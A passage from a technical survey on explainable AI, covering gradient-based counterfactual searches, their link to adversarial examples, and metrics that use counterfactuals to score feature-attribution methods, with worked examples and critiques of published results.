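| Yin and colleagues | Four words | Greedy synonym search | Spearman | Probability within 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Slight noise | 50 noisy copies | Percentage change, divided by a change in input, representation or output | Same label |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | One fixed strength for each change | Five preset changes | SSIM, Spearman, top-100 overlap | Same label |

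The radius needs a norm and a unit, since "radius 0.1" describes very different tests under the L2 and L-infinity norms. It should also suit the data, because a change too small to see in a photograph may be large enough in loan data to describe a different applicant.

An evaluator who reports a maximum should also report the number of draws or search steps. More draws from the same neighbourhood can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a method tested with 50 draws tends to look more stable than one tested with 500. If the explanation method is itself random, the evaluator should also report the method's sample size and whether the seed stayed fixed.

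The similarity measure should match how people will use the explanation. Someone who reads the top three reasons for a refusal needs to know whether those three are stable, while an engineer who looks at a whole heat map may care more about SSIM. Any report of a top-$k$ measure should state both $k$ and the total number of features, as well as the value expected by chance.

Finally, the evaluator should state what condition the prediction had to meet for a pair to be counted, and what share of pairs met it. The images that keep their label under rotation may not be the ones that keep it under noise, so a difference between the two averages may come from the images as well as from the type of change. Comparing only the images that keep their label under both changes would remove that doubt, if enough of them are left.

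## How do iterative gradient methods find counterfactuals?

The gradient of a model's output shows which small change to the input would alter the output fastest. A gradient search for a counterfactual makes that change, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the prediction flips. It also has to keep the altered input close to the original. It can add a penalty for distance to the objective, or it can search within a fixed radius of the input and try different radii to find the smallest one that allows a flip.

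### Counting distance as a cost

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could act on. For example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Training a network means adjusting its weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead:

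$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered input, $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts relative to the distance. The search works as follows:

1. Start from random values for $x'$.
2. Minimise the sum for a fixed $\lambda$, using any optimiser that could train the network.
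3. If the output is still too far from $y'$, raise $\lambda$ and minimise again.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result, since a single run may get stuck in a local minimum.

A model with two features shows the effect of $\lambda$. Let the score be $3a + b - 2$, where a positive score means class 1, and let the input be $(1, 1)$, which scores 2. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance and the target is 0, the best point for a given $\lambda$ has a score of $2/(1 + 10\lambda)$. The score is 0.18 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.02 for $\lambda = 10$, but it never reaches 0, so the prediction never flips. The target must therefore lie slightly past the boundary. With a target of −0.1, the score reaches 0 at $\lambda = 2$, at the point $(0.4, 0.8)$, which is the nearest boundary point to the input, at a distance of 0.632.

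The choice of distance determines which features change. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, moving to $(0.4, 0.8)$ covers a distance of 0.8, while lowering $a$ alone until the score is 0 covers only 0.667. An L1 search would therefore leave $b$ unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommend the L1 norm because a counterfactual that changes few features is easier to understand. They also divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies across the dataset.

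Wachter and colleagues tested their search on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, it assigned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 to race, which the dataset records as either 0 or 1. They then ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. This gave valid values for race, but the search now proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for two of the students. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even large relative changes to them add little to the distance. Dividing each feature's contribution to the distance by that feature's spread brought the proposed averages back to 3.5 and 2.9.

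The corrected search changed every Black student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features a decision depends on.

### Searching within a radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) limits the distance directly. If $\delta_j$ is the total change after $j$ steps, the next step is

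$$\delta_{j+1} = P_r\Big(M\big(\delta_j - \alpha \nabla s(x + \delta_j)\big)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction and $\alpha$ is the step size. The mask $M$ sets the change to zero for every feature outside a chosen set, as Hsieh and colleagues do at each step. The projection $P_r$ then shortens the change to length $r$ if it is longer.

Suppose only $a$ can change in the two-feature model, the step size is 0.1, and there is no limit on the radius yet. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 3, so each step lowers $a$ by 0.3. The score starts at 2 and falls to 1.1, 0.2 and then −0.7, so the label flips on the third step, at a distance of 0.9. The minimum distance needed to flip the label is 0.667, so the last step overshoots the boundary by about 0.233.

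A binary search looks for the smallest radius at which PGD flips the label. It starts with the interval from 0 to 0.9 and runs PGD with the radius set to the midpoint. If the label flips, the minimum is no larger than that radius, so the search discards the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, it discards the lower half.

| Radius | Lowest score reached | Label flips? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
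| 0.450 | 0.650 | No | 0.450 to 0.900 |
| 0.675 | −0.025 | Yes | 0.450 to 0.675 |
| 0.563 | 0.313 | No | 0.563 to 0.675 |
| 0.619 | 0.144 | No | 0.619 to 0.675 |

After seven runs the interval is 0.661 to 0.668.

The minimum distance depends on which features the mask leaves free. For a linear score, the minimum L2 distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector for the free features. This gives $2/3 \approx 0.667$ for changing only $a$, $2/1 = 2$ for only $b$, and $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.632$ for both. Freeing an extra feature can never increase the true minimum, but here freeing $b$ as well as $a$ reduces it by only about 0.03.

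For text, Yin and colleagues change only the embeddings of the chosen words. They use 100 steps of size 1.0 and a binary search over the perturbation radius.

### Where the search falls short

The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, and PGD can miss a change within the radius that would flip the prediction. The size of the smallest flipping change it finds is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum. Hsieh and colleagues note that computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Verification methods give a lower bound by proving that no change within some radius can flip the prediction, but they rejected these methods because they were too slow and their bounds were often too loose.

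A single failure to find an existing counterfactual can also make the binary search return the wrong radius. If PGD had failed at 0.675 in the example, the search would have discarded all smaller radii, including the correct one.

Gradient methods can also fail where the function is flat. For example, if the label changes when the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first section falls below 0.5, a counterfactual lies just over 1.5 away from $x = 2$. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so PGD never moves and finds no flip at any radius.

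A milder version of this problem affects searches that follow the gradient of a probability. In a two-class model, that gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the raw score. The factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999, so the search moves slowest where the model is most confident. Following the raw score or rescaling each gradient to a fixed length avoids this slowdown. If the gradient is exactly zero, only a different starting point will help.

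In text, the altered embeddings may not match any actual words. Trying every permitted value, which worked for race, isn't practical here because three free words and a vocabulary of 30,000 would give 27 trillion sentences to test. A flip in embedding space therefore shows that the model responds to those numbers, but there may be no rewording that has the same effect.

In practice, these searches often fail to find a counterfactual. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues reran five counterfactual methods on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and tried to turn each image into every other class. The method closest to Wachter's succeeded for 61% of the targets on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10. Some of the failures came from time limits and others from software. On one network, whose weights the researchers had converted between formats, the method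 failed almost every time. A flip rate, the share of inputs for which a search finds a counterfactual, therefore depends on the time limit and the code as well as on the model.

### Adversarial examples

Security researchers used the same kind of search to fool image classifiers before anyone proposed using it to explain them. Their adversarial examples look unchanged to a person, but the classifier labels them differently. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an image is "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

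Images are especially prone to this because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score of 2 depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Darkening every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, brings the score to 0. This change has an L2 size of 2, and a person would hardly notice it. Redrawing a stroke by turning 100 pixels from white to black is a change with an L2 size of 10. A search that minimises L2 distance will therefore find the barely visible change rather than the meaningful one.

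Wachter and colleagues suggest two reasons why adversarial examples explain so little. The usual distance functions spread the change over many features, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not represent a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons in *Semantics and explanation*. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that caused errors on most images by changing a single pixel, which is as sparse as a change can be but still explains nothing. They also point out that some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so such images can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that explanations differ from adversarial examples because the changed features mean something to people, who understand a change in income but see no meaning in a change to one pixel.

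*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) instead distinguishes the two by label and distance. An adversarial example must receive a wrong label but need not be the closest one, whereas a counterfactual explanation must be as close as possible but may receive a correct label. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that a bank's model would approve an applicant if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one loan fewer. If the model would also approve her for falsely claiming to own two more pets, that would be an adversarial example. The search can't use this distinction because its objective doesn't include the true label.

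Even an unnatural counterfactual reveals a fact about the model, since the model does give that input a different label. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals describe what a system believes, which need not match reality. Freiesleben reports an argument by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that people do not use. If so, a method that rejects unnatural counterfactuals will hide part of what the model has learned.

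Szegedy and colleagues gave an older account, which Freiesleben also describes, in which adversarial examples lie in regions so improbable that they appear in neither the training data nor the test data. If so, they reveal little about how the model handles ordinary inputs, and the objection to deleting features applies to them too. Under either account, an unnatural counterfactual is valid evidence of where the decision boundary lies near one input, but weak evidence of which features the model relies on in general, and it is useless to someone who wants to know how to get a loan.

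### Grading the counterfactuals

Researchers who want realistic counterfactuals need measures that penalise adversarial ones, and many common measures don't. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) compared three methods: Wachter's search, a gradient search guided by an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), and a generative network, which produced the most realistic images. On photographs of faces, the task was to change whether the classifier detected makeup. The paper measured proximity as the L1 distance plus the L2 distance.

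| Measure | Good result | Wachter's search | Guided search | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | High | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| Proximity | Low | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 | Low | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Fréchet distance | Low | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score | High | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

IM1 reconstructs the counterfactual with two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the original class, and divides the first one's error by the second's. The Fréchet distance compares a whole set of counterfactuals with real images, using statistics of a network's internal activations. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier labels the same way as the first.

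Wachter's search did best on proximity and IM1, although its changes were tiny and unrealistic. On handwritten digits, it also had the best Fréchet distance. In one case, the search was supposed to turn a seven into a nine, but an image that still looked like a seven scored roughly ten times better on proximity than a convincing nine.

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score because they expected adversarial changes to work only on the model for which the search found them. Another of their results supports this. When they changed the numerical range of the pixels in the same digit counterfactuals and trained new classifiers to match, the oracle score of Wachter's search fell from 73% to 48%, while the generative network's went from 93% to 92%. The comparison between methods is less certain because the generative network explained its own predictions, while the other two methods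 explained those of a separate classifier.

The oracle score also drops when a counterfactual correctly reveals a quirk that only the target model has. Agreement between classifiers indicates that a change is meaningful, so the score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Measures of realism can also conflict. Kareem and colleagues used Moran's I, a statistic that is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values. On the digits, the method with the best average IM1, 1.08, had the worst Moran's I, 0.50, while the other methods had values between 0.68 and 0.70.

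### Searching a generative model's latent space

A search can avoid most adversarial changes if every image it considers comes from a generative model. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, first find a code $z$ that approximately reproduces the original image and then adjust the code:

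$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $f$ is the target model's score for the desired class, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each digit image has 784 pixels, but its code has only 64 numbers, and changing those numbers mostly alters the shape of the digit. The search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. For a 6 that the model had misclassified as a 0, the search lengthened the top-left stroke until the model classified it as a 6.

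The method has no distance penalty and stops as soon as it reaches the desired score. This makes it simple to use, but the change it finds may not be the smallest possible, so it is not suited to measuring minimal-perturbation sensitivity.

Other methods use diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes classifier guidance, in which the target model's gradient shifts the noise estimate at each step to steer the image towards the desired class. This is slow because the target model needs clean images, and *FiRe* (2026) notes that producing them from noisy ones usually means running the denoising process repeatedly. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the changes in the regions that matter to the decision and runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline.

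Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replace the gradient search with a single step. They move an image's internal representation along a direction that stands for one concept, decode the result, and check whether the prediction flips. This is up to 2,000 times faster than the leading gradient method. They used it to show that a classifier separating freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on rail tracks. Editing the tracks flipped the prediction 40 times.

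Making counterfactuals more realistic can make them somewhat less faithful to the target model. If the model relies on a fine texture that the generator cannot produce, a search of the generator's latent space won't find it. The tools that guide the search can also influence the result. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, criticise an earlier method, DVCE, that uses gradients from a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. When the two classifiers' gradients differ greatly, DVCE mostly follows the second classifier, so the counterfactual may show what that classifier has learned instead of what the target model has. Luu and colleagues avoid a second classifier by setting the gradient to zero outside the region that an attribution map marks as important, but their counterfactuals can't reveal an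 important region that the map missed.

### Attributions built from the search path

VaPGD, the method of Yin and colleagues from the first section, also uses this search to produce an attribution. It takes 50 PGD steps within a fixed radius and lets every word's embedding move. A word's score is the distance its embedding has moved by the end, whether or not the prediction has flipped. With a single step, VaPGD reduces to the plain gradient.

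Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, combine the search with integrated gradients. They object that the usual black baseline and straight line have nothing to do with the model or the input. On a photograph of a Doberman, a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of the dog, and the straight line may cross saturated regions, which adds noise to the scores. IG² replaces both the baseline and the line:

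1. Choose a reference image $x^r$ that belongs to a different class.
2. Starting from the original input, compute the gradient of the squared distance between the current image and the reference, measured in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length, take a step that reduces the distance, and save the new image.
4. After a set number of steps, use the final image as the baseline and add up the gradients of the original class score along the saved path.

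The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f(\gamma_j)}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\partial \|\tilde{f}(\gamma_j) - \tilde{f}(x^r)\|^2}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\eta}{W_j}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is a saved image, $f$ is the score for the original class, $\tilde{f}$ is the internal layer, $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ is the length of the second gradient. The method takes its name from the product of the two gradients. A feature scores highly if it affects the original prediction and also helps to bring the image closer to the reference.

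In the two-feature model, suppose the internal layer is the score itself and the reference has a score of 0. The path then runs from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.4, 0.8)$, and IG² attributes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ to $a$ and $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ to $b$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ attributes 3 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. Both methods rank $a$ first, but the ratio is 9 to 1 for IG² and 3 to 1 for integrated gradients, because IG² in effect squares the weights.

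Zhuo and Ge call the endpoint a counterfactual, but the algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps and never checks whether the label has changed. A different reference image can change the path and the scores. The algorithm also searches in pixel space, and its objective doesn't require a realistic image, so the baseline may be an adversarial example.

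## How is a counterfactual used to score an explanation?

If an attribution correctly ranks some features as the most important, changing those features should be an easy way to change the prediction. An evaluator can check this by running a counterfactual search that can alter only the top-ranked features, and recording how large a change it needs, how often it succeeds, or both. Other tests compare the explanation of the original input with that of the counterfactual, and give credit if the two differ.

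### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Hsieh and colleagues introduced minimal-perturbation sensitivity in 2020. For an input $x$ and a set of features $S$, they define

$$\epsilon^*_S(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $\delta$ is the change to the input. They make two assumptions about a good explanation. With the other features fixed, even a small change to the important ones should be able to flip the prediction. With the important features fixed, changes to the others should have less influence. The first assumption calls for a low $\epsilon^*$ on the top-ranked features and the second for a high $\epsilon^*$ on the remaining ones. Vu and Thai (2019), in *c-Eval*, had already proposed a metric like the second: the smallest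 change that flips the prediction while the explanation's features keep their values.

Both quantities depend on how many features count as top-ranked, so Hsieh and colleagues vary that number, plot $\epsilon^*$ against it and report the area under the curve. In the two-feature model from the previous section, the smallest change that flipped the prediction was 0.667 when only $a$ changed, 2 when only $b$ changed and 0.632 when both could change. The area under the curve from one to two features is the average of its values at those two points. This area is 0.649 for an explanation that ranks $a$ first and 1.316 for one that ranks $b$ first, so the first explanation scores better.

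Hsieh and colleagues used PGD to estimate the distances under the L2 norm and averaged the results over 100 random examples. These are the areas for the top-ranked features, and lower is better. Areas from different datasets can't be compared.

| Explanation | MNIST | ImageNet | Yahoo! Answers (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 43.97 | 2.41 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 45.53 | 2.91 |
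| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 46.28 | 3.14 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 60.02 | 3.34 |
| Occlusion | 104.38 | 58.46 | 4.04 |
| Random ranking | 193.75 | 56.11 | 7.64 |

Greedy-AS is their own method and builds its ranking to minimise this quantity, so its first place mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A simple greedy version adds the feature that lowers $\epsilon^*$ most at each step, but it misses pairs of features that matter only together. Greedy-AS instead estimates how much each feature helps on average when it joins the chosen set along with a random selection of the others.

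The plain gradient's good result surprised Hsieh and colleagues. They suggest it does well because it needs no reference value, but for a linear model there is a simpler reason. The change needed to flip the prediction is smaller when the features allowed to change have larger weights, so the best possible ranking orders features by the size of their weights, as the gradient does. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, lowering the final capital by 1,000 dollars requires cutting $x_1$ by about 952 dollars or $x_2$ by 100 dollars. By this test, $x_2$ should therefore rank first, even though $x_1$ contributes most of the final capital.

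On ImageNet, a random ranking beat both SHAP and occlusion. Random pixels do fairly well when many pixels matter a little. If all the weights in a linear model have the same size, a change to a random tenth of the pixels has to be only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as a change to the whole image to have the same effect, and a change to a random half has to be 1.4 times as large. Yet in a deletion test on ImageNet, SHAP had the best score of all, with an area of 143 compared with 220 for Greedy-AS and 315 for random. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP scored well by finding adversarial artefacts, pixels that are easy to exploit but mean nothing to a person. This is plausible, but a test that relies on adversarial search could have the same problem.

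The perturbation test can also give credit for something absent from the input. When the classifier sees a 7, some black pixels beside the stroke matter because turning them white would make the digit a 4 or a 0. Occlusion with a black reference value gives those pixels no score, since replacing black with black changes nothing. Hsieh and colleagues also defined a targeted version that counts only flips to a chosen class. For one 7, the explanation of why it was not a 9 highlighted the upper left, where an extra stroke would close the loop, and the explanation for 2 highlighted the lower right, where a 2 has its horizontal base.

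Because PGD can miss the closest counterfactual, a ranking can score worse simply because the search failed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes EVA, a method that uses verified bounds instead. It includes a proof that EVA's rankings are optimal under Hsieh and colleagues' metric once the chosen set contains every feature that the smallest unrestricted change alters. Beyond that point, the distance cannot fall any further. However, under the L2 norm the smallest change usually alters nearly every feature a little, so the ranking may reach that point only near its end.

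Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, object that an adversarial attack designed for a whole image may not work properly when it applies to only some of the pixels. Their alternative, which doesn't search for an attack, adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image, repeats this several times, and measures how fast the model's accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best, as they had expected. But the test favors the gradient, because it is by definition the direction that changes the output fastest for a small step of fixed length.

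### Perturbing and rewriting words

Text has no equivalent of slightly darkening a pixel. Yin and colleagues therefore apply the definition to word embeddings:

$$\epsilon_{r_k} = \min \|\delta_{r_k}\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(e(x) + \delta_{r_k}\big) \neq y$$

Here $e(x)$ is the table of embeddings for the text, $y$ is the original prediction, and $\delta_{r_k}$ is a change that is zero for every word outside the top-ranked set $r_k$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the L2 norm over all the numbers in the table. For classification, the reported score is the area under the curve of the smallest changes for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of words.

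For example, BERT classifies one sentence as positive although it contains the verb "hate". Deleting "hate" hardly affects the prediction, because the word was not a reason for calling the sentence positive, so the word is unimportant by the comprehensiveness metric. But a small adversarial change to its embedding, perhaps towards a more strongly negative verb, might turn the prediction negative, so explanations that rank "hate" highly score better on the perturbation test.

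Whether "hate" is important depends on what the reader wants to know. An explanation that highlights it could mislead someone who asks why the model predicted positive, because the word isn't evidence for that label, but it is a good answer for someone who asks what could easily have changed the outcome. The perturbation score cannot distinguish between these two roles because it is a distance, which has no sign.

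Another example is a negative sentence whose meaning depends on "not" and "hold" together. Deletion breaks the connection between them, and "hold" scores lower than "will" on comprehensiveness. Perturbation leaves the rest of the sentence in place, and both "not" and "hold" are rated as important.

Deletion does more damage when the model's output is a structure instead of a label. For example, a grammar parser given "I saw a cat with a telescope" has to attach "with a telescope" to either "saw" or "cat". Yin and colleagues compared the parser's full output before and after each kind of test. For the four explanation methods they checked, the similarity was 0.95 or 0.96 after perturbation and between 0.79 and 0.82 after deletion. The perturbation test therefore stays closer to the decision being explained.

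Yin and colleagues also tested whether the two scores respond to the order of words within the top-ranked set. On 50 film-review sentences, they replaced the top four words one at a time with random words from the same sentence, starting with the fourth. A good metric should change most at the last step, when they replaced the top word. The perturbation score did, while comprehensiveness changed by similar amounts at each step. However, they used VaPGD's rankings for the perturbation score and LIME's for comprehensiveness, so the difference may come from the rankings instead of the metrics.

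To avoid embeddings that match no real word, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, have a second language model rewrite the text:

1. Mask the 10% of words that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Give the masked text to the second model, called the editor, along with the label that the target model considered second most likely, and have it fill the gaps to fit that label.
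3. If the target model's prediction has not flipped, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The score is the average share of words masked by the end, so lower is better. The rewritten texts were also checked for naturalness. A text failed if it was less likely under the target model than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma-2b not trained on the task, between 1 and 11% of the rewritten texts failed, compared with more than 97% of texts in which an "unknown" token replaced the important words. For a version trained on the task, texts from either method rarely failed.

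On film reviews, with the smallest editor and the task-trained version, ranking words by gradient size needed 33.5% of words, single-word erasure 35.5%, and a random ranking 44.6%. KernelSHAP (44.1%) and integrated gradients (45.7%) did no better than random. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because it used only 5 steps along the path, while Yin and colleagues used 50. On news articles with four classes, all the methods scored between 42% and 47%, so the test barely separates them, partly because every failed search counts as 50%.

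The editor also affects the score. It can write a decisive word into any gap, so a flip may depend more on what it adds than on which words it had to replace. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects to perturbation tests in general, including Hsieh and colleagues', because even natural-looking changes may produce inputs outside the model's data distribution. Its own tests change the model or the training data instead of the input.

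### Combining flip rate and distance

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a problem with testing an explanation by deleting the words it picks. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". The model labels the first positive and the second negative, and the explanation correctly picks the last word of each. Deleting that word makes the two texts identical, so the model must give them the same label, and only one of the two predictions can flip. The deletion test will therefore fault one of two correct explanations. A counterfactual test would replace the word instead, which could flip both predictions.

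Their score divides the flip rate (which they call validity) by the average distance between the inputs and their counterfactuals:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\text{flip rate}}{\text{proximity}} = \frac{\sum_{i} I(\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_i^{\text{cf}})}{\sum_{i} \text{dist}(x_i, x_i^{\text{cf}})}$$

$\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for input $x_i$, $\hat{y}_i^{\text{cf}}$ is the prediction for its counterfactual, and $I$ is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Higher scores are better. For example, a flip rate of 90% at an average distance of 0.1 gives a score of 9. A "soft" version replaces the flip rate with how much the probability of the original class falls on average.

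For categorical features, the search tries combinations of permitted values for the selected features until the label changes. If a model predicts that someone is a student and the explanation picks the age group "10–16", the search might find that changing it to "35–48" changes the prediction. If no combination works and the evaluator can see probabilities, the search returns the combination that most lowers the probability of the original label. Otherwise, it returns a random combination, which counts as a failure.

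For word embeddings, the search minimises

$$\sum_{j} \|w_j - w_j^{\text{cf}}\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot p(\hat{y} \mid x^{\text{cf}})$$

where $w_j$ is the original embedding of the $j$-th selected word, $w_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the altered one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prediction relative to the distance. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' search, but Ge and colleagues' algorithm does not raise the weight when the search falls short. It can therefore settle near the original input without a flip.

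Failures of this kind distort the score, because their distances count towards the average. Suppose the search flips all ten inputs with one explanation, each at a distance of 1, for a score of 10/10, or 1. With another explanation, it flips only five inputs at a distance of 1, and in the other five cases it fails and returns to the original input. The score is then 5/5, which is also 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* restricts its framework to tests that choose their comparison inputs without further queries to the model's score. A counterfactual search queries the model at every step, so its result depends on the search as well as the explanation.

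Ge and colleagues tested the score where they could work out the right answer. They trained logistic regression, a model simple enough to read the important features from its weights, on two datasets: Adults, which has 15,682 census records labelled by income, and Movie Reviews, which has about 10,400 short excerpts. Each explainer picked one feature per input. The truth for an explainer was the share of inputs for which it picked the feature that mattered to the model. Besides LIME and random picks, they tested three other methods:

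- Omission deletes one feature at a time and records the effect.
- Anchor looks for a rule that keeps the prediction the same when other features change.
- Decision Boundary samples points around the input and picks the one that flips the label with the fewest edits.

The model's own important features served as a sixth explainer. The results for Movie Reviews were:

| Explainer | Picked the right word | Flip rate | Proximity | Score |
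|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression itself | 100% | 95.0% | 0.078 | 12.26 |
| Anchor | 53.9% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 8.45 |
| LIME | 30.7% | 91.0% | 0.119 | 7.62 |
| Decision Boundary | 9.5% | 89.4% | 0.138 | 6.50 |
| Random | 7.9% | 87.4% | 0.157 | 5.56 |
| Omission | 4.9% | 89.2% | 0.141 | 6.35 |

(The flip rate in the first row is the one that the score and the proximity imply.)

The score ranks the explainers correctly except that it swaps the last two. Ge and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of explainers in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six explainers make 15 pairs, so one misordered pair gives $(14 - 1)/15 = 0.867$. On Adults, every pair was in the right order, so the correlation was 1.0. The best removal-based score reached 0.733 on each dataset, which means two misordered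 pairs.

The lead on Movie Reviews is therefore a single pair. Comprehensiveness also mistakenly ranked Omission above Random, and its only other mistake was ranking Omission above Decision Boundary. On Adults the lead is two pairs, both involving LIME, which comprehensiveness ranked too low. But the perfect correlation there also depends on Omission scoring above Random, and their flip rates were 6.89% and 6.82%, or 108 and 107 flips in a test set of about 1,568 records.

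Omission's comprehensiveness on Movie Reviews was also oddly low, at 0.048 compared with 0.227 for the model's own features. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of deletion, and Omission picks the feature whose deletion has the largest effect, so it should have scored very well. Omission may have deleted words in a different way from the metric, or counted rises in probability as well as falls. The new score's lead on Movie Reviews therefore comes from a pair that includes an explainer that may not have worked as intended.

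Random words flipped the label 87% of the time, so a flip alone is weak evidence of a good explanation. Differences in score come mostly from the distance, which halves from Random to the model's own features, while the flip rate rises by a factor of only 1.09. On Adults, swapping one category for another always counts as the same distance, $\sqrt{2}$, so the flip rate alone determines the ranking.

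Flip rates can distinguish explanations well when the search is limited to a few edits, which gives it far less freedom than a search that can move an embedding in any direction. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) presents FOCAL, a system that predicts whether software tests will pass or fail and highlights the program statements behind each prediction. On 300 predicted failures, a search that could delete or replace FOCAL's top three statements flipped 85.7% of the predictions, compared with 10.3% for three random statements.

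The linear model raises another problem for the Movie Reviews result. The classifier concatenates the word embeddings and gives each position in the sentence its own weights. The smallest change at position $j$ that flips the prediction therefore has size $|s| / \|w_j\|$, where $s$ is the raw score and $w_j$ now stands for the weights at that position. This formula has no term for the word at that position, so a word that contributed nothing to the prediction could get an excellent score because of where it stood. Ge and colleagues refer readers to a textbook for the procedure they used to identify the important words. If they used the size of the weights, the test favoured their metric from the start. If they used each word's contribution, the agreement is more impressive.

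The published soft scores for Movie Reviews do not follow the stated formula. Each equals 1 divided by the proximity, as if the probability had always fallen by 1. Applying the formula with the published falls in probability gives the same ranking but different scores: 10.99 for the model's own features, 7.55 for Anchor, 6.82 for LIME, 5.79 for Decision Boundary, 5.66 for Omission and 4.94 for Random.

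A smaller test on Adults used two features per explanation and four explainers. The soft score ranked the explainers correctly, while the removal-based scores each misordered one of the six pairs of explainers. LIME and Anchor were almost tied on the soft score, at 0.0699 and 0.0702.

### Requiring the explanation to change

Besides testing which features matter, a counterfactual can serve as a second input to explain. Manna and Sett (2024) use it this way in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They argue that if a model gives two similar texts different labels, its reasoning must have differed, so a faithful explanation should differ too. They call the size of the difference between the two explanations adversarial sensitivity.

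Their attacks do not use the target model's gradient, so as not to favour explanation methods that do. The first replaces words with similar ones, the second misspells words, and the third changes details such as names, places and numbers. A counterfactual counts only if the model gives its new label a probability of at least 70%. The distance between the two explanations is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

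where $\tau$ is a form of Kendall's correlation that can handle lists of different lengths. (A misspelt word may split into more tokens than the original.) The distance is 0 if the two rankings are the same, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are some of the averages for BERT, on film reviews with two classes and news articles with four:

| Explainer | Reviews, similar words | Reviews, names and numbers | News, similar words | News, names and numbers |
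|---|---|---|---|---|
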